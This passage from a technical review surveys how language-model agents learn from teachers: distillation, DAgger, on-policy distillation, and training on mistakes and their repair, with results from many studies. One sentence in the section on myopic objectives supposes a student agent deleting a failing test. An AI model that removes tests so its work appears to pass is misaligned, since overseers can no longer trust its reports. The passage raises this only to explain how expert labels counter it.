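A weaker agent may also be the better teacher because its text is more probable under the student model. Dang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models learn more easily from text to which they already assign high probability, and DeepSeek may write more like the Qwen students than Claude does. This similarity can't fully explain the difference, since Claude's students improved when Claude changed its behavior.

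For a web-search agent, *Search More, Think Less* (2026) keeps only the shortest correct trajectory when a teacher has solved a task several times, and caps the length at 64,000 tokens. This is compatible with the filter used by Raoof and colleagues, who removed attempts of fewer than five turns but didn't seek out the longest. A trajectory can be too short to show any checking, or so long that it includes many aimless steps.

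### Recordings of people using computers

The teacher can also be a person. AgentNet, the dataset from *OpenCUA* (2025), contains 22,625 recordings of people carrying out tasks on desktop computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. Software running in the background on the person's own machine captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on display. One drag of the mouse produces a long series of positions, so the software condenses the raw signals into steps, each with a state and an action. The person then reviews the result and describes the goal.

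People don't usually write down why they clicked on something, whereas a language model's record includes its reasoning. *ScaleCUA* (2025) later adds an instruction and a written rationale to each step of its human recordings. A model trained on them learns to produce reasoning that the demonstrator never wrote and may not have followed. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) infers the clicks and typing themselves from tutorial videos and combines this data with about 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations.

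Human recordings did badly in a direct comparison with model-generated ones. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning UI-TARS 7B, a model that could already operate a desktop, and testing it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Training on the human recordings in AgentNet lowered its success rate from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training on 93,000 model-generated trajectories raised it to 45.0%.

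The synthetic set had about four times as many trajectories, and its developers set up some of the practice desktops with configurations from OSWorld, so the practice resembled the test. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are poor demonstrators. The model's score fell below its starting point after training on the human recordings, which suggests that they conflicted with something it had already learned, perhaps the way it formats actions.

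One advantage of synthetic data is that developers can tailor it to a student's weaknesses. The pipeline for *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) combines skills from a long list into new tasks, has a teacher agent carry them out, and filters the results with a language-model judge. The developers then add or refine skills for the next round based on the student's performance.

### What students pick up from their teachers

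The OpenThoughts-Agent results give some idea of which abilities a student acquires. The last column below shows how much of the gap between Qwen3-32B and its teacher closed after training on the 100,000 trajectories. The teacher's scores come from a slightly different compressed version of GLM-4.7 than the one that generated the demonstrations.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher | Gap closed |
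|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling functions correctly) | 68.3% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 98% |
| MedAgentBench (working with patient records) | 6.8% | 47.8% | 55.4% | 84% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.5% | 26.2% | 32.7% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 29.1% | 54.0% | 63.9% | 72% |
| FinanceAgent (analyzing company filings) | 9.3% | 44.0% | 60.0% | 68% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 9.7% | 23.6% | 45.4% | 39% |
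| Aider Polyglot (hard programming exercises) | 28.9% | 32.4% | 46.5% | 20% |
| **Average** | **22.8%** | **44.8%** | **55.7%** | **67%** |

The student caught up most in the mechanics of using tools. It nearly matched the teacher on BFCL, but stronger models also score about 86% there, so the test may be too easy to show the remaining difference. The jump on MedAgentBench is more informative because none of the four task sources was medical. The student most likely learned how to operate an unfamiliar system, not medicine. Together with the masking tests, this suggests that fine-tuning mainly teaches an agent to write valid commands, use tools and check before acting.

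Agents improved least on hard programming exercises and research questions, which depend more on a model's knowledge and reasoning ability. A trajectory shows the teacher's solution but rarely all the knowledge needed to reach it.

A small student model can match its teacher if the choices are few enough. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to coordinate the repair of formal planning problems by picking one of 21 specialized programs at each decision. With three fixed rules for the easy decisions, it matched or exceeded the success rate of its teacher, GPT-5-mini.

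In open-ended work, student models usually still score below their teachers. Yang and colleagues' best student model scored 24.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on about 15,000 trajectories, while DeepSeek scored 39.3%. Part of the shortfall is due to the students' size. When trained on the same 100,000 OpenThoughts-Agent trajectories, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 27.4% and the larger student averaged 44.8%.

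But a model of about 30 billion parameters can do better. Raoof and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and slightly smaller model not trained on their data, and it averaged 57.8%, more than GLM-4.7 itself. The student's lower score must therefore be at least partly due to its older pretraining, the limited set of demonstrations or imitation as a method. The experiments can't separate these causes because all the fine-tuning runs started from Qwen3 models.

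## Training on the situations the learner itself reaches

The student learns only from states that the teacher reached, however carefully developers choose the teacher and trim its trajectories. If the agent fixing the calendar bug edits the wrong function at step 12, no competent engineer's record shows what to do at step 13. The obvious remedy is to let the student work and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

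### DAgger

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Each round goes as follows:

1. The expert and the learner share control of the task. At each step the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. In the first round β is usually 1, which produces ordinary demonstrations.
2. The expert labels every visited state with the action it would take there, even if the learner was in control.
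3. These labeled states join all those from earlier rounds, and behavior cloning on the whole collection produces a new learner.
4. The developers lower β and repeat. After the last round, they keep the policy that did best in validation.

Suppose the learner is in control at step 12 of the calendar task and edits the function that prints dates instead of the one that computes them. The expert's label for that step is to edit the leap-year check, but the learner's edit is carried out. At step 13 the expert's label is to undo that edit, but the learner runs the tests instead. The state at step 14 now contains a wrong edit and two new test failures, and the expert again recommends undoing the edit. Expert records rarely contain states like this, or others the learner might reach, such as one with a malformed command and its error message, or one where it has already run the same search three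 times.

In the μTε bound on a clone's loss, ε is the error rate in states that the clone itself reaches. DAgger trains on those states, so it can lower ε directly if some policy the learner can represent does well on all the collected states.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game with a track floating in space. A clone of a human driver kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were all alike and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the learner no longer fell. In Super Mario Bros., a clone of the expert often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance. The DAgger learner also got stuck, but then received labels showing how to get out.

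### Letting the expert finish

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A policy that drives off immediately could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

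Their alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the learner perform the task up to a random step and try one action. The expert then finishes the task, and the learner trains to choose actions after which the expert's remaining cost is low. Suppose each step adds 1 to the cost. After a harmless wrong edit, the expert might need ten steps instead of eight. If the learner has deleted the only copy of the code, the expert might use all 18 remaining steps without finishing the task, so AggreVaTe would treat the deletion as a much worse mistake.

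However, this method can fail when the expert is more skilled than the learner. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. The method rates each road by how well the expert would do on it, and the expert drives the short one without trouble, so the learner chooses it too. If the learner can't drive that precisely, it eventually falls.

### DAgger for software agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied both ideas to bug fixing. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialized in code. Training used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests.

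In the DAgger version, the teacher took every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the rest. Even at 60%, there is an 87% chance that the student has taken at least one of the first four turns, so most later states partly result from its own actions. In the other version, the student worked for up to 40 turns and then the teacher finished the task. The researchers took this handover from AggreVaTe, but they trained the student to predict the teacher's action in every visited state instead of using costs as AggreVaTe does.

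The table shows the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 tasks that the researchers couldn't set up.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
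| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat the best baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 and 3.6 points at the two sizes. With 466 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither lead is conclusive alone. Because DAgger led at both sizes, chance is a less likely explanation. The RL run used only 293 tasks, so its result is weak evidence about RL in general.

SFT also had less data, 684 successful trajectories, while DAgger collected 512 attempts per round and discarded only those without a valid patch. But Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples too. At the largest sample size, the 4B student reached 26% on a 100-task subset with DAgger and 19% with SFT. They also measured how far the student's token probabilities were from the teacher's in states the student reached. With SFT, this gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10, then grew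 to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence that DAgger reduced distribution shift.

The students still weren't good engineers after training with DAgger. The 4B student submitted a patch on 98% of tasks, but most of those patches failed. A language-model judge attributed 64% of the failed submissions to a wrong solution and 20% to editing the wrong file. Training on labels from more states can't fully make up for a weak understanding of the code.

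### Grading the student's own words

In on-policy distillation, the student performs the task alone, and the teacher grades each token the student wrote instead of supplying a better one. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) developed the method for text generation. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the published training recipes of several major models, including Qwen3 and GLM-5, now include this method or a close variant.

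The grade for an action a in state s is

$$w(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is ln 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the grade is +0.47. The *reverse KL divergence* is the negative of this grade averaged over the student's own choices, and it is zero when the two policies agree.

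Li and colleagues show that the main methods all raise or lower log π(a | s) and differ only in where the states and actions come from and how much weight each pair gets:

| Method | Whose states | Whose actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher's | Teacher's | 1 |
| DAgger | Reached by both together | Teacher's | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | Teacher's log-probability minus student's |
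| RL | Student's | Student's | How far the attempt's score beats the average |

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models, while DAgger needs only the teacher's answer. A weak student is also a problem for distillation, because its early attempts at a long task mostly fail and the teacher ends up grading hopeless situations. In DAgger, the teacher can take a turn itself to get the attempt moving again.

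Grading one token at a time can also miss a mistake's consequences. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows a student answering a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the phrases that began the error but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Similarly, after a coding agent makes a wrong diagnosis, the teacher may assign a high probability to the bad edit that results.

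### A teacher the student can't copy

Training on the student's own attempts may help for reasons besides limiting the errors that grow over long tasks. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that the benefit also depends on whether the student can represent the teacher's policy.

They first improved a base model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. This guaranteed that the student could represent its teacher. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, SFT matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from a source that the student couldn't represent, such as a much larger model, SFT fell well short.

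Their theory shows that this can happen even in a task with one step. Suppose a teacher fixes date bugs with an intricate formula in 99% of records and with plain if-statements in 1%. Both work, but the student can only manage if-statements. Define

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π* is the best policy the student can represent, x is a task and y a complete answer. Here C is 1/0.01, or 100. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to C, because most of them show something the student can't use.

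If the student writes its own fixes and the teacher grades them, the if-statements appear immediately. The teacher gives them a probability of only 1%, but that is still a good grade if it gives broken fixes a probability of one in a million. The method fails when, among the answers the student can produce, other qualities affect the teacher's grades more than correctness does. For instance, a teacher that favors short code might grade a student's short broken fix above its long working one.

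The choice of teacher affected how much the student improved. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that started at 25.0% on competition mathematics reached 32.8% with one 7-billion-parameter teacher and 27.1% with another. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* likewise finds that a higher-scoring teacher isn't enough. The teacher must also have a way of thinking compatible with the student's and offer abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered.

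Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that errors typically grow as fast as the worst case when a student can't represent its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 and an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it differed greatly in the length of their answers, with a statistical distance of 30%, but their scores differed by only 5.5 points. Much of what the student failed to copy evidently didn't affect whether its answers were right.

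These experiments used problems that a model answers in a single response, so they don't rule out compounding errors in agents, whose commands change files and websites. Li's small student models learned from a larger teacher on long tasks, and either explanation could account for their gains.

### Trying the alternatives without a reward

A student can also learn from its own actions without consulting the expert again. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from states recorded from the expert. In each state, the untrained student proposed several actions other than the expert's, and the researchers ran them and saved the results without scoring them.

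They used this data in two ways. In *implicit world modeling*, the student first learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message after entering an invalid date, and then trains on the expert's actions. In *self-reflection*, the model receives the results of both the expert's action and its own alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's is better. The student then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

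| Task, with an 8B Llama model | Imitation alone | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip within constraints | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Buying an item in a simulated store | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Household chores in text | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Using realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments tested, though some gains were under one point. Seeing the consequences of alternative actions seems to be essential. When a model explained expert actions without trying any alternatives, training on its explanations lowered success in the simulated store from 47.3% to 25.0%.

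The method covers fewer states than DAgger because each experiment starts from a state the expert reached and goes only one action off the expert's path. A student that makes five mistakes in a row still ends up in an unfamiliar state. Developers also need an environment they can repeatedly reset to the same state, which is easy with a test copy of a website but not with a live one.

### Explaining the mistake

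A language-model expert can both correct the student's mistakes and explain them. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an expert review every turn of the student's attempts and, for each wrong turn, write a short critique and the action the student should have taken. The training example keeps the mistake in the context and adds a message that the last action was wrong, which the finished agent won't receive when it works on a task. The student is trained to write the critique and then the correction.

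The researchers tested four students on customer-service tasks and the simulated store. Adding critiques improved success by an average of 8.4 points over training on corrected actions alone. The largest gain was for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model in the store:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| Corrected action, mistake removed | 31.6% |
| Corrected action, mistake kept in view | 37.1% |
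| Critique only | 54.8% |
| Critique and corrected action | 58.9% |

Learning to explain the mistakes helped more than learning the corrections, even though the critique-only student never trained on a corrected action. Zeng and colleagues have no theory of why. In the store, students trained only to clone the expert's trajectories did worse than untrained ones. They copied the expert's searching but kept at it until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. But on the customer-service tasks, cloning worked slightly better than critiques for two of the three students compared.

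The expert saw reference solutions and the grading criteria, which an ordinary teacher lacks. Without them, the customer-service scores fell by an average of 7.5 points. With them, a 31-billion-parameter model could improve from 65.1% to 69.4% on those tasks by criticizing itself, so part of the expert's apparent skill comes from having this information. The corrections also describe what the student should have done instead of the mistake, rather than how to recover from it.

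### An expert in unfamiliar territory

DAgger needs an expert available throughout training. Li's five rounds allowed up to 100 turns in each of 2,560 attempts, so the teacher might have to supply as many as 256,000 labels, which a model can do at some expense but a human engineer can't.

The expert must also know what to do in states it would never have reached itself. When a teacher model labels a student's state, its input includes the student's mistakes. Cheng's experiments with wrong solutions suggest that this could mislead the teacher too. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the student's text became steadily less predictable to the teacher as an attempt went on, and longer training didn't help. Its remedy, similar to DAgger's, is to have the teacher take some of the turns at first and gradually hand over to the student.

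*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) reports that in simulated retail support, the teacher's signal was most reliable before the student's first wrong action, but the student most needs advice after it. Length alone did not make the teacher drift toward the student's way of writing, partly because the software removed the student's old reasoning from the history. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026), which deals with tasks of tens or hundreds of turns, has the teacher complete attempts that the student began. This at least tests whether the teacher can get out of the situation the student reached.

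### Is it still myopic?

In DAgger, the student's earlier actions help determine which states it trains on later, but the update doesn't reward it for steering toward states where it agrees with the expert more often. Once a round is over, its states are fixed data, and the gradient only changes the probability of the expert's action in each of them. If a file search at step 6 leads to a state where agreement is more likely, the search gets no credit for that. DAgger's training objective is therefore still myopic, even though its data come from whole attempts.

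A small exception arises at the end, when developers choose among the policies from different rounds. Choosing by agreement with the expert could favor a policy that steers toward states where agreement is easy, like the car that drives off the cliff. But choosing among perhaps 20 policies exerts much weaker pressure than thousands of gradient updates.

On-policy distillation can be myopic or not. Let $w_k$ be the teacher's grade for the student's choice at step k. The total weight on an earlier step t can be

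$$W_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, w_k$$

With γ = 0, each choice gets only its own grade. Thinking Machines Lab uses this setting because higher values didn't improve performance. With γ = 1, a choice also gets credit for the grades that follow, so training can reward steering toward states where the student matches the teacher easily. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the token-by-token version myopic and shows that the whole-sequence version amounts to RL with the teacher's grades as the reward. The original AggreVaTe isn't myopic, because it trains on the cost of everything that happens after an action.

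Much of the safety argument for imitation still applies to the myopic versions. If a student deletes a failing test, a careful expert will label restoring it as the correct next step. But this protection depends on the expert's judgment in states it would never have entered, where its advice is least reliable.

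## Demonstrations that contain mistakes and their repair

Developers can get part of DAgger's benefit without keeping an expert on call by using prerecorded demonstrations that include mistakes and show how to repair them.

### What flawless recordings leave out

In Miranda's two-state example, an agent on track slips with probability p at each step, and an agent off track gets back with probability r. In the long run, slips and repairs balance. If x is the share of time the agent spends off track, then p(1 − x) = rx, which gives

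$$x = \frac{p}{p + r}$$

If an agent slips with probability p = 0.01 at each step, it is off track about 2% of the time when its chance r of recovering at each step is 0.5, and half the time when r is 0.01. This share depends only on the ratio of p to r, so raising r from 0.01 to 0.5 helps as much as making slips fifty times rarer, from one in 100 steps to one in 5,000.

The agent starts on track, so the damage takes a while to build up. The table shows the chance that the agent is off track at a given step, with p = 0.01 throughout.

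| Chance of repair per step | At step 30 | At step 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 8.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 22.7% | 43.4% | 50% |
| 0 | 26.0% | 63.4% | 100% |

Flawless recordings contain only on-track states, so the cloning loss only trains a policy to avoid slips. Two policies with the same slip rate p get the same loss even if one has a recovery rate r of 0.5 and the other 0.01. A clone may still be able to recover, since its pretraining text includes many descriptions of people fixing their mistakes, but the demonstrations don't train it to.

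### Adding noise while the expert works

Pomerleau's sideways-shifted camera images were an early way to show a driving network how to return to the middle of the road. A more general method is to disturb the expert during the recording. For example, if a car adds a small random turn to every steering command, it keeps wandering and the driver keeps bringing it back, so the recording contains many small recoveries. DART, a robotics method from 2017, does this over several rounds and adjusts the noise based on the current learner's behavior.

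One round of plain random noise can be enough, according to Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In the version they analyze, half the recordings are ordinary. In the other half, the machine adds noise of size σ to each action before executing it, while the recording keeps the action that the expert intended. The clone's squared error over T steps is then at most on the order of

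$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{squared imitation error on the mixed recordings}$$

Simchowitz and colleagues had shown that without such disturbances, error can grow exponentially with T in unstable systems, whatever the learning method. The new bound assumes that the expert can steady the system after a small disturbance, that the system, the expert and the clone respond smoothly to small changes, and that the noise isn't too large.

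Plain noise works because it enters the system through the same controls as the clone's own errors. The system magnifies small disturbances more in some directions than in others. Noise therefore pushes it furthest in the directions where errors would grow fastest, and the recordings contain the most recoveries there. Training also needs the ordinary recordings, because noise can shift the path that the expert follows. A clone trained only on disturbed recordings may keep an error that more data doesn't remove.

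This doesn't translate easily to language-model agents. Changing one letter of a file path usually produces an error message, not a slightly different path. The theory also covers only states close to the expert's, but a single wrong edit can put a coding agent in a situation no engineer would have reached. Developers of such agents therefore either invent mistakes or collect real ones.

### Invented mistakes

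The simplest approach is to insert a mistake into a successful record and follow it immediately with a correction. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how GUI-Reflection, a dataset of 8,640 phone-use trajectories, does this. Its trajectories average only 3.8 steps. TermiGen injects errors into generated command-line tasks. Yang and colleagues list a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score of 18.0% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained on 3,500 TermiGen trajectories and 3.4% for the model without that training, although the two used different harnesses.

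The mistake can also come from the agent's tools, as in *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, 2025), where a request times out or a service returns garbled data. The researchers cut each record off at the failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation that dealt with it, for example by trying again, switching to another tool or giving up gracefully. This produced more than 50,000 trajectories, and training put extra weight on the corrective steps.

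On their own test, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way recovered from 89.7% of failures, while one trained only on successful records recovered from 32.8%. But the finished agent also had help while it worked, because software looked up the most similar of about 55 known failures and supplied the matching remedy. The contribution of training is easier to see with this lookup turned off:

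| Model | Trained on successes | Trained on repairs, no lookup | Trained on repairs, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12B | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training on repairs helped two of these models a great deal, but Llama did no better than when it was trained on successful records alone. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may not carry over to real services.

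Invented mistakes can also teach an agent to continue normally after an error has been fixed. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) train an agent to prefer the expert's action to a plausible wrong action that the agent itself proposes. In some training examples, they insert an earlier error and its correction into the history but leave the correct next action unchanged. The agent thus practices not being misled by errors in its history, which is the weakness behind self-conditioning. For a 2-billion-parameter model, leaving out these examples lowered accuracy on altered versions of a tool-use test from 85.5% to 78.5% but barely changed accuracy on the standard version. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that the method can't show an agent the states its own long-run behavior would lead to.

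That limitation applies to invented mistakes generally. A developer has to guess what will go wrong, and a student model that learns to fix invented mistakes may not recognize its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that models trained on invented mistakes often repeated a mistake they had just caught, possibly for this reason.

### Repairing the learner's own failures

Using an agent's real failures avoids having to guess which mistakes it would make. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on half of the available expert trajectories. This model then attempted the remaining tasks while a much larger Qwen model checked each step. When the Qwen model marked a step as wrong, it wrote a first-person reflection, as if the agent had noticed the mistake, and a correcting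 action. The attempt then continued from the corrected step.

The researchers kept 708 attempts that included such corrections and ended in success, and trained a fresh copy of the model on these plus the original half of the expert data. Training on that half alone gave an average reward of 0.624 across household chores, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Adding the 708 corrected attempts raised it to 0.672, while adding the other half of the expert data, roughly 2,800 trajectories, raised it only to 0.636.

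A model can also repair its own failures. In *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Pi and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each of 3,000 mathematics problems eight times. The researchers took the first half of each failed attempt and had the model continue it five times. They then trained the model to produce the continuations that reached the right answer, given the problem and the first half of the failed attempt. Agent-R is an earlier example of self-training on failed trajectories.

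After training on 6,000 examples that contained mistakes and their repair, the model scored 37.5% on the 2025 AIME competition problems, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of fully correct solutions. With 10,000 examples, the scores were 43.3% and 30.0%. Training on a mix of the two kinds gave slightly better results still on most tests.

Some of these gains may be unrelated to recovery. Half of a failed attempt may not contain the error. Also, a problem enters this training set only if the model has failed it at least once, so the repaired examples may come from harder problems than the correct solutions do. After training, the model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on one set of problems, compared with 60 for the other model. This suggests somewhat more correction, but the difference could partly be a change of style.

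### Copying the repair but not the mistake

If a student trained on every step of a repaired trajectory, it would learn to make the mistake as well as to fix it. The usual remedy is to leave the mistaken steps out of the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 0 for a mistaken step and 1 for every other step, so the student doesn't learn to make the mistake. The mistake stays in the state, so the student still learns what to do after a wrong edit. Deleting the mistake would remove the situation that the repair is meant for. In Zeng and colleagues' simulated store, corrections worked better when the mistake remained visible.

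In the two-state example, copying mistakes raises p, the chance of slipping at each step, and copying repairs raises r, the chance of recovering at each step off track. Suppose every 30-step record contains one mistake, and a clone trained on all steps learns to slip at the same rate, about 3.3% per step. If it also learns to recover with a 50% chance at each step, it spends 6% of its time off track. If the mistakes are masked in training and p stays at 0.01, that falls to 2%. But even the clone trained on the mistakes does far better than one with p and r both at 0.01, which is off track half the time.

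This may explain why Chen and colleagues saw little change when they removed the mask from the agent that a teacher had corrected step by step. Its average reward fell only from 0.672 to 0.665. Performance dropped on unfamiliar science tasks but rose on familiar household chores, where a wrong action may do less harm.

Masking matters more when mistakes are frequent. Zhang and colleagues added strong noise to the actions of a simulated running robot at every step. The noise improved the clone when the recordings kept the expert's intended actions, but the clone failed badly when they kept the disturbed actions, because every label then contained an error.

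### Mistakes that surface 17 steps later

Most of these methods repair a mistake soon after it happens. Hu and colleagues studied mistakes that stay hidden. Their agents worked on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including email, a calendar and online shops. One agent had to order a trophy for each award category in a document, but it counted nine categories instead of ten and ordered nine trophies. No error message appeared, because an order for nine trophies is valid.

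To find such mistakes reliably, the researchers linked short tasks so that the result of one became an input to the next. They used a program to run each combined task and record the correct value at every stage. They could then trace an agent's failure to its *root cause*, the earliest action that spoiled the task and that the agent never undid. Human annotators checked the root-cause labels for the test set.

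Among 619 failures by six agents, wrong plans and misread information caused 57.3%, while slips in execution, such as clicking in the wrong place, caused 19.1%. The rest involved stopping too early or running out of steps. The median delay before an error became evident was 17 steps, and 60% of the errors that became evident did so only at the last step. By contrast, in a sample of human computer-use recordings from AgentNet, 84.3% of errors were slips in execution, which are usually visible immediately.

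In the two-state example, an agent that slips once per 100 steps and then needs two steps on average to repair the error is off track 2% of the time. If every slip also stays hidden for 17 steps first, each one keeps the agent off track for 19 steps, and the share rises to 16%. Better repair can shorten only the last two of those steps, so the agent has to look for mistakes before they show.

To test recovery, the researchers restored the computer to its state at the root cause of a failure, or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 starting points. Each agent took over from its own failures with no warning that something was wrong. It had three tries at each starting point, and a full recovery in any of them counted as a success.

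The best result was 25.5%, by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%, and the three smaller open models never exceeded 6.4%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The strongest agents' scores are also based on few cases, because these agents failed less often to begin with. GPT-5.5 supplied only 69 of the 2,250 starting points, spread over six delays. Each agent was tested only on tasks it had already failed, so the scores don't rank the agents fairly against each other.

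Agents often didn't notice that anything was wrong. In their reasoning after taking over, they acknowledged a problem in the earlier work at most 44% of the time, as judged by a language model. Even when agents recognized the error, they succeeded in only 15.6% of runs, compared with 12.2% of the other runs, according to an automatic check of the final state. Many agents identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or corrected only some of its consequences.

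### Training on hidden mistakes

Hu and colleagues also built a training set of 8,577 repaired trajectories from 377 tasks. The set contains fewer distinct failures than trajectories, since one failure can yield several trajectories with different delays. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters wrote most of the attempted repairs with the help of hints. The first hint identified the mistaken step. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence that contradicted the step, and a third named the affected data. If the model still failed, a stronger teacher took over. The researchers kept the first repair that a verifier accepted, removed the hint, and trained the same Qwen model on the repair alone.

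For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same number of tokens from successful trajectories on the same tasks. The first three rows of the table are averages over the model's own earlier failures. The last two show full success within three tries when the model starts a task from scratch.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained on successes | Trained on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the inherited error | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
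| Partial credit after taking over | 5.0% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Full recovery | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Fresh tasks, same environment | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| Fresh tasks on live websites | 24.1% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

Training on the repairs helped much more than training on the same amount of successful data. The largest practical gain was on fresh tasks, even though the model still rarely recovered fully from an inherited error. This is plausibly because an agent working from scratch can catch a mistake soon after making it. The trained model also handled recent errors best. It fully recovered in 4.7% of cases when it took over right at the root cause, but in none when it took over 20 or 25 steps later.

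The agents failed at long delays partly because they could see only the last 20 screenshots. After 25 steps, the screen on which the mistake happened was no longer visible, so an agent had to infer the cause from its effects. The hints may also have contributed. A model told which step was wrong can go straight to it, but the student has to copy that move without the hint. If nothing in its context points to the mistake, the student can't learn why the repair begins where it does. Hu and colleagues removed repairs that mentioned hinted information, but that doesn't give the student the missing evidence.

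The difference between repairs and successful trajectories may also have another explanation. Repairs come from failed attempts, so they may include more of the difficult situations than successful trajectories do, even within the same set of tasks. The awareness test used only histories that contained an error, so it doesn't show how often the trained model flags a mistake where there is none, although the model's better results on fresh tasks suggest that false alarms did little harm.

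### Why more error messages didn't make better lessons

Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They suspected that DeepSeek was a good teacher of command-line agents because its longer trajectories contained more errors and repairs, and they tested this in two ways.

In the first test, DeepSeek attempted about 1,100 hard tasks five times each. The researchers trained one pair of students on the shortest successful attempt at each task and another pair on the longest.

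| | Shortest successes | Longest successes |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Turns with errors | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 8B student's score | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 32B student's score | 13.9% | 12.7% |

The longer attempts taught slightly less, though differences of about one point on an 89-task benchmark could easily be chance.

For the second test, the researchers removed every trajectory in which the terminal had printed an error message. This left 1,700 tasks for which all four teachers had error-free trajectories. The ranking hardly changed: the 32-billion-parameter students scored 19.1% with DeepSeek as the teacher, 15.4% with GLM-5, 11.2% with Qwen3.5-Plus and 10.5% with Claude. Compared with training on all 8,100 tasks, DeepSeek's student lost 1.5 points, while the others lost between four and six. If DeepSeek's strength as a teacher came from showing repairs, its student should have lost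 the most.

These results don't contradict those of Hu and colleagues, because neither test measured the effect of adding repairs to flawless records. Both groups in the first test contained errors, so that test shows only that going from 2.7 to 3.8 errors per attempt didn't help. The second test explains why some teachers are better than others, but it doesn't compare clean and repaired trajectories from one teacher in datasets of equal size.

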